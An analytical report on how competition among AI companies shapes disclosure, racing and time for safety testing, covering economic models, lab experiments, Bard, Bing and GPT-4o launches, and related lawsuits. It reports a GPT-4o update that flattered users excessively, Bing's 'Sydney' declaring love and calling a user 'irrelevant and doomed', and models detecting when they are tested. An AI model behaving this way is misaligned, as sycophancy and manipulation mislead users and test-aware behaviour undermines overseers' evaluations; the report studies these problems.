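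The leader can publish its result before the rival has one. The rival can't directly see whether the leader is continuing the project, but publication shows that it is, because a leader that had given up would gain nothing by publishing. Publication also helps the rival if its own result turns out worse than the leader's, because it can use the published work to close a share s of the gap.

A rival that is sure the leader is continuing will finish only if α(1 + x)/2 is at least c, so its own result, x, must be at least 2c/α − 1. With the invented values c = 0.4 and α = 0.6, that cutoff is one third. If s is 0.5, so that publication closes half the gap, Gill's assumptions give the following chances that the rival quits.

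| What the leader does | Chance that the rival quits |
| --- | --- |
| Publishes a result of 0.3 | 33% |
| Publishes a result of 0.4 | 27% |
| Publishes a result of 0.6 | 7% |
| Publishes a result of 0.7 or more | 0% |
| Says nothing | 22% |

A rival with a poor result of 0.1 would quit if it knew only that the leader was continuing. If the leader published a result of 0.6, the rival's 0.1 would rise to 0.35, just enough for it to stay in. The leader in this example therefore drops the project if its result is below about 0.09, publishes if the result is between 0.09 and 0.45, and keeps any better result secret. Silence still deters some rivals, because they know a silent leader probably has a good result.

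Whether the leader gains from disclosure depends on how much finishing costs and how strong the competition is. When finishing is cheap and competition is mild, nothing will drive the rival out, so the leader keeps quiet. When competition is strong and costs are moderate, the leader always continues and the rival expects this, so the leader again gains nothing by publishing. Disclosure works best when finishing is very expensive, because it then always drives the rival out, no matter what the rival learns from it.

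Gill's model favours disclosure when development is expensive relative to the prize. Frontier models are very expensive, but investors expect an enormous prize, so the expense alone is not a reason to disclose. Disclosure also works by removing doubt about whether the leader will continue. Nobody doubts that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google will train another model, so their rivals would learn little about that from an announcement. The model also understates how much a leak hurts the leader, because the leader's profit in it depends on whether the rival stays, not on how good the rival's product becomes.

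A rival can learn from a leader's success even if the leader reveals no methods. Jansen (1999), in *Strategic Information Revelation and Revenue Sharing in an R&D Race*, separates two effects of early success. The strategic effect is that one company's progress discourages the others. The informational effect is that success shows that the problem is easier than people thought, which draws competitors in. Jansen's example of the informational effect is IBM's 1986 breakthrough in superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance), which started a race for better ones.

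Jansen argues that, under the strategic effect, a company would always announce progress if it could prove the progress without revealing its content, but that it usually can't. AI companies have partly escaped this problem because outsiders can test a model's abilities through a website without learning how its makers trained it. This makes a lead easier to prove, but it also shows every competitor that the ability is achievable.

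### When news of success invites competition

Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, work out when each effect is stronger. In their model, the leader has applied for a patent and can announce this before the patent office publishes the application, normally after 18 months. The announcement reveals that a new technology exists, but not how it works. A rival then decides whether to pay for its own research.

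News that the leader already has the technology lowers what a rival can gain from developing it. Success would have given the rival an advantage over a leader without the technology, but now it only saves the rival some licence fees. If the two companies' projects are similar, however, the news also raises the rival's chance of success.

In Angenendt and Ganglmair's numerical example, research costs the rival 0.33. Success is worth 2 to the rival if the leader lacks the technology and 0.375 if the leader has it. Before any announcement, the rival sees a 50% chance that the leader has succeeded. Similarity runs from 0, where the rival learns nothing about its own prospects from the leader's success, to 1, where the leader's success guarantees that the rival would succeed too.

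| Similarity of the projects | Rival's chance of success if the leader has succeeded | Expected gain from research if the leader is silent | Expected gain after an announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.23 | 0.36 |

At a similarity of 0.2, the announcement stops research that the rival would otherwise have done, while at 0.9 it leads the rival to do research it would otherwise have skipped. Between about 0.64 and 0.78, the rival does no research with or without the announcement.

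Angenendt and Ganglmair also consider how a rival immediately reacts in the market. If companies compete mainly on how much they produce, a rival that hears of a better technology cuts its output, which helps the leader. If they compete mainly on price, the rival cuts its prices, which hurts the leader. A leader should therefore announce more often in industries where companies compete on output and where research projects differ.

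To test this, they collected 1,797 American press releases from 2015 to 2021 in which companies announced pending patents. At least one company announced a pending patent in 35.2% of the industries with output-type competition, compared with 29.8% of those with price-type competition. Announcements were also rarer where companies described their products in similar terms, which the study uses as a proxy for similar research. Both patterns remain in a regression that adjusts for the share of very small companies, but the first is only marginally significant without that adjustment.

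The evidence shows when companies make announcements, not whether any rival gave up as a result. Other differences between the industries could also explain the results of comparing them. Industries with many very small companies had more announcements, which fits earlier findings that start-ups disclose patents to attract outside funding. Some announcements may therefore be meant for investors as well as rivals.

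Frontier AI companies look more like the high-similarity case. They train the same general kind of model on similar chips and hire from one another, so one company's success is good evidence that the others can succeed too. American law keeps the patent announcements honest by penalising false claims about patents. Claims to have the best AI model lack this check, because they can be true on one measure and false on another.

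### Products that don't exist yet

Software companies have long announced products well before they could sell them. Products that arrive much later than promised, or never, are known as vaporware. Gill cites a study by Bayus and colleagues of 123 important software products that companies announced between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 60% launched at least six months after they were announced, and 22% launched at least a year after. Competitors complained that Microsoft sometimes announced software it had not yet developed.

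An early announcement can deter a rival if companies risk a penalty for making false ones. In the model by Bayus and colleagues, a company that misses its promised date risks a penalty under competition law. Only a company with low development costs can promise an early date at acceptable risk, so a rival that sees such a promise infers that it faces a strong opponent. Without the penalty, a weak company could promise the same date, and the rival would learn nothing from it.

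The announcement may instead be aimed at customers. Gill also points to work by Farrell and Saloner on products that become more useful as more people use them. A customer who expects a better product to become the standard may put off buying the existing one, so the company that makes the existing product loses sales before the new one is available.

This tactic should work less well for AI models than it did for office software, because a business that can switch easily has little reason to wait. It works better when a customer is about to commit to one supplier for years.

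### When investors are listening

A company can compare the gains and losses from different audiences on one scale. Suppose a market is worth 100 to a company that has it alone and 60 to one that shares it. If an announcement raises the rival's chance of quitting by 10 percentage points, the company gains 10% of the difference, or 4. If it also loses 6 because the announcement leaks knowledge, it would be better off by 2 staying silent.

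If the same announcement also attracts investors and makes capital cheaper by 5, the company comes out 3 ahead and should announce. The announcement then needs to raise the rival's chance of quitting by only 2.5 percentage points to offset the leak, compared with 15 points without investors. If the loss from the leak were only 3, the company would gain from announcing even if this made the rival slightly less likely to quit. A company may therefore advertise a lead to investors even when it would rather hide that lead from its rivals.

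For AI companies, the effect on capital could easily be the largest of the three. Anthropic raised $141 billion by selling stakes, and if investors had paid 1% more for them, it would have received another $1.4 billion. Google depends less on new investors, though it still cares about its share price.

In related work, researchers have tested whether competition makes companies overstate their investment in AI, known as AI washing, or understate it, known as AI hushing. Most of the companies studied use AI rather than develop it. In theory, competition could have either effect, because it makes a company more eager to look advanced but also more worried about revealing useful information to rivals.

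Ju sorts American public companies into tenths relative to their peers, once by how much they talk about past AI investment in annual reports or earnings calls, and once by the share of their employees with AI skills. The score is the talk rank minus the staff rank, so a company in the eighth tenth for talk and the fifth for staff scores +3, which counts as washing. A negative score counts as hushing. To measure pressure, Ju compares competitors' research spending over five years with the company's own.

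Companies facing stronger competitors invest more in AI and talk more about it, but the talk grows faster than the investment, so washing rises with competitive pressure. An increase of one standard deviation in pressure (a typical difference between companies) widens the gap between talk and investment by 0.78 of a tenth. Ju finds the same result using US state tax credits for research, which raise spending by competitors in other states without directly changing the company's own spending. The effect is stronger among leaders and laggards in AI investment, and among companies that can raise money from shareholders cheaply.

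An abstract of another version of *Caught up in the AI rat race* adds that the effect disappears when companies are very worried about revealing secrets. This matches the example above, where the harm from a serious enough leak outweighs the benefit of cheaper capital. Companies that overstate their investment because of competitive pressure attract more capital than those that report it accurately, but they operate less efficiently and innovate slightly less in AI.

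The effect is modest, and the measure has a weakness. A company that buys its AI from OpenAI may use a lot of it while employing few specialists, so it would count as AI washing even if everything it told investors was true. But Ju finds that lawsuits over exaggerated AI claims are concentrated among companies with high scores, so the measure captures at least some real exaggeration.

Investors discount vague claims about AI. *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* (Basnet, Elias and colleagues, 2025) sorted the mentions of AI in large and mid-sized American companies' annual reports from 2005 to 2018. About 60% of the mentions described concrete plans or uses. When a company first included such a description, its market value rose relative to the cost of its assets, while vague mentions had no effect. Companies that stayed silent or vague while their competitors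 gave specifics lost value.

That last result gives a company a reason to answer a rival's announcement even if it has nothing ready. It doesn't show that investors can spot a specific false claim, and the data end four years before ChatGPT. Together the two studies suggest that an AI company under pressure will publicize its results but say little about its methods. Benchmark scores suit this purpose because they impress investors without revealing much to rival engineers. They can also make a model look better than it is, as the later case of Meta's Llama 4 shows.

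### Falling behind in the laboratory

Experiments can test more directly how a rival responds to hearing that it is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and had each play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the points if they tied.

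Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned, but only if they won or tied. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Even when the maximum was 90%, a player whose opponent always played Safe could win by choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds, with only a 10% chance of a setback. That was worth about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and splitting the prize.

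Of 471 recruits, 340 finished. They did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that they would. People's taste for risk, measured in an earlier gambling task, did not predict how they played either. The researchers later added a 10% version, in which people played differently than in the other two. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this difference. One caption reports more Unsafe choices at the higher risks, while the discussion and the regression point to fewer.

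The researchers found the result in the title by searching the data after these predictions failed. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. In the fullest regression, this raised the odds by about 80% for a player whose own last choice was Safe. In the type of model the researchers had originally planned, which allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout, the increase was only about a third and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players preferred Unsafe from the start.

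The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first move. When both had just chosen Unsafe, each step of lead was instead associated with higher odds of choosing Unsafe, perhaps partly because risky players tend to get ahead. The experiment supports the idea that a careful player may abandon caution after falling behind, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

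The game also differs from an AI race. Players couldn't quit, and they saw each other's true position after every round, so nobody could exaggerate their progress. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so there were no outsiders whose losses a player might ignore. Players could go faster only by giving up safety, whereas an AI company can also speed up by buying chips and hiring staff.

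In two experiments on research races where the main cost was money, falling behind had the opposite effect. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* reports that stronger competition made players who were level invest more in research and those who were behind invest less, especially when little time was left. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players worked hardest when tied, less hard when leading, and least when behind. They also invested more after knowledge had spilled over to them in the previous round, a response that Gill's leader risks by publishing.

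These findings are compatible, because a lead could reduce a rival's total effort and still make the rival less careful. A competitor that is behind has less reason to spend money on a race it will probably lose. But it also has less to lose from a gamble, so it may skip precautions to gain speed.

### The same game with language models as players

Both researchers from the human experiment also worked on *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds of the race. The humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average. GPT-5.4-nano came close at 54%, and three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The rates were lower for Claude Opus 5 (33%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano (17%).

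Behaviour could differ even when averages were similar. Individual people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while most models stayed within a narrow range. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was the distance between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

A player's position in the race had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was in front or tied for first. When the researchers told it to act as a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when in front. Pham and colleagues explain this the same way they explain the human data, by suggesting that players who take more risks are more likely to be leading. GPT-5.4-nano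 hardly responded to its position. Instructions about the executive's attitude to risk had a much larger effect, changing the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points depending on the model.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Larger models would probably do better, but the test does not show how much of the seven models' play was strategic.

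This experiment is weak evidence about how AI companies behave. Managers don't play like GPT-5-nano, and a model's choices in a short game depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. This sensitivity would matter more if companies began to leave decisions about launches or testing to their models.

### Telling real companies about their competitors

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed what real companies believed. About 3,080 companies answered questions that the researchers added to a Bank of Italy survey. Each company guessed what share of similar companies used AI or robots. The researchers then told a random half the actual share and asked all the companies about their plans for 2027.

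Companies had guessed too low, by 24.6 percentage points on average. Those that learned the true figure raised their forecast of competitors' future adoption by 8.1 points, and the share planning to use robots rose from 37.6% to 44.3%. Plans to use AI hardly changed, with estimated effects of +2.1 points for AI that makes predictions and −0.2 points for AI that generates text or images. The margins of error include effects as large as 7.4 and 5.1 points, respectively, so the response could still be similar to the one for robots.

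*Innovation without borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger response to news about AI in a similar follow-up experiment, run in late 2025 with 3,316 companies in twelve European Union countries. Companies that received the news planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.33% for the rest. News about domestic competitors accounted for the effect, while news about companies in Germany, France and Italy had no detectable influence on companies in other countries.

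Both studies measure plans, which companies may not carry out. They also leave the motive unclear. A company may invest because it fears losing customers, or because it takes its competitors' choices as evidence that the technology works. Baumann and colleagues find a stronger response where the home market has more competition, which suggests that companies fear losing customers. In the Italian study, companies in concentrated markets responded too, which suggests that they were also learning from their competitors' choices.

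For a frontier developer, the closest parallel is news that several rivals have adopted a promising method or are building larger data centres, rather than one company's claim that it has won. The Italian and European companies learned from a central bank, which had no reason to exaggerate, that many of their peers had adopted a technology. Anyone could buy that technology, so they could catch up by spending money. They did not respond to foreign news, but frontier developers might, since Moonshot and Anthropic compete for the same American customers.

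### Which rivals give up

No study covered here isolates the effect of one AI company's claim to be ahead, but the evidence suggests that such a claim is more likely to spur the closest competitors than to discourage them. They have the money to respond, and their methods are similar enough that one company's success raises the others' hopes. They can also hope to win back customers who switch easily. A company that has already committed to years of payments for computing would save little by quitting.

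Discouragement is more plausible among companies that are further behind. A start-up that would need tens of billions of dollars to train a competing model may decide, or be forced by investors, to build products on another company's model instead. A developer that can't keep up may turn to cheaper or more specialised models. If such companies leave the frontier, fewer are left to race, which lowers the risk in Gan's model. But the benefit may be small, because the companies most likely to leave are those least able to influence the speed of the race.

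In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take more precautions when its lead is large. Exaggerating a lead doesn't give a company more time for testing, because the company knows how close its competitors really are. But a competitor that believes the claim and can't buy enough chips to close the supposed gap has a new reason to spend less time on its own tests.

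## Launches timed against a rival, and the time left for testing

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but held it back as too risky, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times for an April 2023 investigation, which Communications Today also ran as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within five months Microsoft and Google had both released their own chatbots. In May 2024 OpenAI announced a new model, GPT-4o, the day before a Google event. In each case reporters obtained internal documents or accounts from staff, which are better evidence of motives than launch dates are.

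### What ChatGPT changed at Google

Google's management declared a "code red", or emergency, in response to ChatGPT. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times, which had obtained a memo and a recording, that chief executive Sundar Pichai had upended the work of many groups. Google reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety, and elsewhere to build and release AI products before a conference in May 2023.

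The following month, the newspaper described a slide presentation about these plans in a report that the Deccan Herald reprinted. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with a chatbot. For the chatbot search, it prioritized factual accuracy, safety and keeping out misinformation. It set a lower standard for some other products, where it would try to limit hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. The slides also described a fast-track review called the Green Lane and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept in a release.

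Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the executives on its technology review council that Pichai was pushing hard to release AI products. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group, later told her staff that Walker's message at the meeting was "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives said they would keep to their safety standards.

Gennai also told her reviewers that they might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scores its products in several categories to decide whether they are ready. She said child safety still required 100%, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, which means reducing bias. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal, reported the remark and drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Few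 pieces of evidence link competition to a lower release standard so directly, because a manager named the score and gave the pace of releases as the reason.

Google had a commercial reason for its earlier caution as well as a safety one. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on an ad. Verdict reports that in a later antitrust trial, government lawyers tried to show that Google had held back technology that threatened its dominance. A Google executive, Reid, testified that the company had hesitated because the technology was new and made mistakes. Both reasons may have played a part, but to the extent that Google was protecting its advertising, the delay that ChatGPT ended had served Google more than the public.

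Google's leaders also saw that millions of people were happy to use ChatGPT even though it often got facts wrong, and they concluded that the public might forgive such faults in Google's products if the company called them "experiments". In the model by Choi and colleagues, a company can let its rival take the first risk and then follow once it has seen the result. Google's change of course partly fits that pattern. But this lesson alone doesn't explain the code red, because Google could have launched a chatbot at its own pace.

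### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft planned its Bing chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so fear of ChatGPT can't explain the decision to build the chatbot, though ChatGPT's success may have added urgency. Microsoft had first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided in the summer of 2022 that OpenAI's technology was ready for Microsoft's products. The Bing chatbot ran partly on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

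Nadella was open about his competitive motive. In interviews around the launch on February 7, 2023, he called search "a new race" and said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance". *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) put Google's share of the search market at about 93% and Bing's at slightly over 3%, so Microsoft had little to lose and a lot to gain from a new kind of search.

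Ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in 2022 that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some people who worked on Bing thought a search engine was a particularly bad place for a system that sometimes made things up. Microsoft moved most of one ethics team to other groups in October 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing.

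The best-known statement of Microsoft's attitude is an internal email from March 2023, but Bing's chatbot had already been out for about a month, so the email came too late to explain the launch. In it, Sam Schillace, an executive, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He thought the first company to introduce a product in a new market wins in the long run, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks".

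Microsoft tested its chatbot for longer than many later models were tested. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company began working with OpenAI in late summer 2022 to find GPT-4's weaknesses. Red teams, testers who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, worked first on GPT-4 itself and then on the chatbot. Microsoft also automated some of the testing by having an AI system play the user and GPT-4 label the resulting conversations for harmful content. Staff refined GPT-4's labelling instructions until its labels largely agreed with those of people. The company then admitted users gradually from a waiting list.

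The chatbot still behaved strangely within days. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) reported that Roose concluded it was "not ready for human contact". Microsoft's launch demonstration had also contained errors, according to Fortune (2023).

A week after the launch, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or draw it into a tone the company hadn't intended. Microsoft also said that 71% of users had given the AI answers a thumbs up, and that it could not develop such a product "solely in the lab". The company soon limited the length of conversations. Its technology chief, Kevin Scott, told Roose that problems like these would be impossible to find in a lab.

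But a user in India seems to have discovered them months earlier. On November 23, 2022, he complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft did confirm that it had tested a chatbot called Sydney, based on earlier models, in India, and said that the tests had helped shape the new Bing. If the complaint was genuine, Microsoft had about eleven weeks of warning, but its process for getting user reports to people who could act on them failed, and a longer testing period would not have fixed that.

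### Bard and Alphabet's shares

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, one day before Microsoft's event. The timing suggests that Google wanted to speak first, and one analyst told Reuters that Google had been scrambling to catch up and had rushed the announcement. Reid rejected that conclusion in her testimony and pointed out that Microsoft's presentation had errors too. The documented code red shows that ChatGPT sped up Google's AI work overall, but it is an inference that Google chose that Monday because of Microsoft.

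A promotional video showed Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters pointed out the mistake on February 8, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day, with its shares down as much as 9%. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, also mention that a Google presentation that morning had disappointed investors because it gave no details about when Bard would join the main search engine. Microsoft's shares rose by about 3%. Investors were therefore reacting to at least two things, a careless error and a sign that Google was behind.

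The second worry seems to have mattered more. In May 2023, Google presented a more conversational search engine and made its chatbot more widely available, and Alphabet's shares rose 12% in about a week. Wittenstein (2023), in *Alphabet defies its doubters and adds $115 billion in value*, quotes a portfolio manager who said the products put Alphabet "more solidly in the winner camp". A manager at Google who watched the share price from February to May would have learned to check demonstrations carefully and to release products quickly.

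Neither lesson has much to do with harm to users. When Google asked employees to try Bard before its release, one reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. Investors were upset by the telescope mistake, which hurt nobody, but the share price might not move if bad diving advice killed a customer.

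Google opened Bard to some users on March 21, about six weeks after announcing it, which gave reviewers time to raise objections. In February an employee posted a note that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the note. In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process said that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

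Gennai disputes this. She said that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether to launch an experiment, that she had added risks to their document, and that a group of senior leaders made the decision. Google said it had limited the release because of the internal debates. Some employees thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. On either account, Google's leaders knew about the objections when they went ahead. More weeks of testing would have added to the record of concerns, but they had already chosen to launch despite that record.

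Microsoft gained little from going first. Bing was still a minor competitor in October 2023, according to Fortune (2023). *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (The Decoder, 2023) reports that Nadella later described his challenge to Google as "exuberance". Schillace's rule about the first company to launch did not hold in this case, though Bing may have stayed small because Google responded so fast. Still, people in both companies acted as if going first in search would bring far more than it did.

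### GPT-4o and its week of tests

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Palazzolo and Huang wrote in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’* that OpenAI might have drawn some attention away from Google. That interpretation is based on the timing. The available accounts from inside OpenAI describe a fixed date but don't say why the company's leaders chose it.

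Accounts of rushed testing before the launch of GPT-4o come mainly from a July 2024 Washington Post article, which the Sun Journal reprinted. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply a new set of tests for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Three people said that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry through these tests to meet the May launch date, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers finished in one week.

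A member of the team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, gave a more favourable account. The team saw in April that time would be short and rehearsed for weeks before the final model arrived. It had booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars. This person said a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed" and the company's safety advisers had little time to study the results. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work. She also promised more time in future.

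The team and OpenAI's leaders had also agreed that if the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback was a real precaution, and it also shows how firmly the company held to its date, because OpenAI could still have launched a model in May after a bad result.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* rates the model low in three of the four categories of catastrophic risk and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. Employees had expected the model to pass its safety tests. No evidence has emerged that the week of tests missed an ability that could cause a catastrophe.

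In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them excessively, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI said afterwards that its test scores and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. This happened almost a year after GPT-4o's launch, so it isn't evidence about the week in May 2024. It does illustrate how a company can run all its tests, however slowly, and miss a fault that none of them measures.

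### What the lawsuits allege

Families and users argue in court that GPT-4o was dangerous from the start. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. On the same day the company published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In seven more suits filed in November, plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025). Four of the seven people concerned had died by suicide.

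In December 2025 the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The heirs claimed that ChatGPT had intensified the son's delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). The son's estate filed its own suit in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that a federal judge declined to pause the estate's suit for the state proceedings because he doubted that they would resolve it.

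Most of the suits are now coordinated in San Francisco. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) calls the proceeding the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the court found that the cases share questions of law and fact. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These orders cover where and how the cases will proceed, not whether OpenAI hurried its tests or whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

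Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 complaints filed over two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. They also allege that it moved from one release to the next with too little safety testing, and they cite whistleblowers who had warned of the dangers. Some of this may repeat what the whistleblowers had already told reporters, so each complaint can't be assumed to add new evidence.

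A verdict might not settle whether OpenAI rushed the launch either. Under strict product liability, plaintiffs can win by proving that a product was defective and caused the harm, even if its maker took great care. Negligence depends more on the company's conduct, so a negligence claim gives the families a stronger reason to demand test schedules, internal warnings and messages about the launch date. To show that rushing caused a death, they would also have to show that OpenAI would have found and fixed the fault if it had taken more time.

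### From months to days

Complaints about testing time went beyond GPT-4o. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that eight people who tested models for OpenAI, both staff and outsiders, had been getting "just days" for work they said would normally take several months. One tester called the change "a recipe for disaster". TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarises the report. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 and had found some worrying abilities only after two months. Some had less than a week to test o3, a model built to reason at length before answering.

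The report attributed the rush to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of competitors, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Testers also complained that OpenAI sometimes evaluated a less advanced version than the one it released. If the final version had gained new abilities, even a long test of the earlier one could have missed them.

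In December 2025, OpenAI declared a code red, three years after Google had done so. Google had released Gemini 3, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that a new reasoning model would come out the following week and had beaten Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. He also wrote that ChatGPT needed major improvements. Goldman (2025) suggested that employees might be cancelling their holiday plans.

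The memo is good evidence that a rival's model changed what OpenAI's staff worked on, but weaker evidence that it changed the new model itself, since a system a week from release has already been through nearly all of its training. A code red at that point could affect only the last steps, which include the final safety tests and the choice of launch date. Goldman does not report how long those tests lasted. An earlier schedule with a later launch date would show that OpenAI had brought the launch forward, and a record of the planned tests would show whether it dropped any.

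By July 2026, some outside testers of several companies' models were complaining to the news site Axios that they had days to test where they used to have weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also describes other obstacles. Testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they run out of queries before they run out of time. Larger tests need more computing power. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative.

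| Model | Reported testing time | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Testers' work before OpenAI's public release |
| GPT-4o (2024) | One week | Final tests for catastrophic risks, after weeks of rehearsal |
| o3 (2025) | Less than a week | The time that some testers had |
| Frontier models (mid-2026) | Days instead of weeks | The time that some outside testers had |

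The trend is clear enough, but the figures don't form a consistent series. They cover different people and different parts of the work, and most come from anonymous testers who were unhappy with their deadlines. Satisfied testers have less reason to talk to reporters. But outside testers rely on companies to give them access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, told Axios that they have to stay on the companies' good side. This may keep other testers from speaking up.

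Companies also release models more often than they did in 2023, which leaves less time to test each one even if total effort stays the same. Testing 12 small releases for two weeks each takes as long as testing one big release for 24 weeks. Frequent small releases may even be safer if each model differs only slightly from the last, but they are more dangerous if a small update can change behaviour a lot, as the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic did.

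### When shorter testing could be enough

Suppose a model has a dangerous weakness that would take one tester 100 working days to find on average, and that testers search independently at a steady rate. One tester has a 63% chance of finding it in 100 days and a 5% chance in five days. But 20 testers working for five days also have a 63% chance, because the total effort is the same. A company with enough people, or with software that does the same work, can shorten its testing from months to a week without missing more weaknesses.

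That calculation holds only if everyone works at full speed. If a usage cap limits the 20 testers to a quarter of the work they could otherwise do, their chance falls to about 22%. The restrictions that testers described in 2026 therefore matter as much as the number of days they have, and a company could lift many of those restrictions without moving its launch date.

Some problems take time to appear, however many people look for them. A chatbot might encourage one person's delusions over weeks of conversation, and 20 testers with a day each won't see that happen. Software can simulate a long conversation in minutes, but this can reveal the problem only if someone thinks to simulate a user who is becoming ill. Microsoft had simulated conversations for Bing, but long ones still surprised the company.

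The best argument for shorter tests is that testers gain experience. People who took two months to find a worrying ability in GPT-4 know where to look in its successor, and they can reuse the tests they wrote. But this experience is of little help in finding new kinds of dangerous abilities, and it doesn't help at all if a company cites an earlier model's results instead of testing the new model, which the testers also accused OpenAI of doing.

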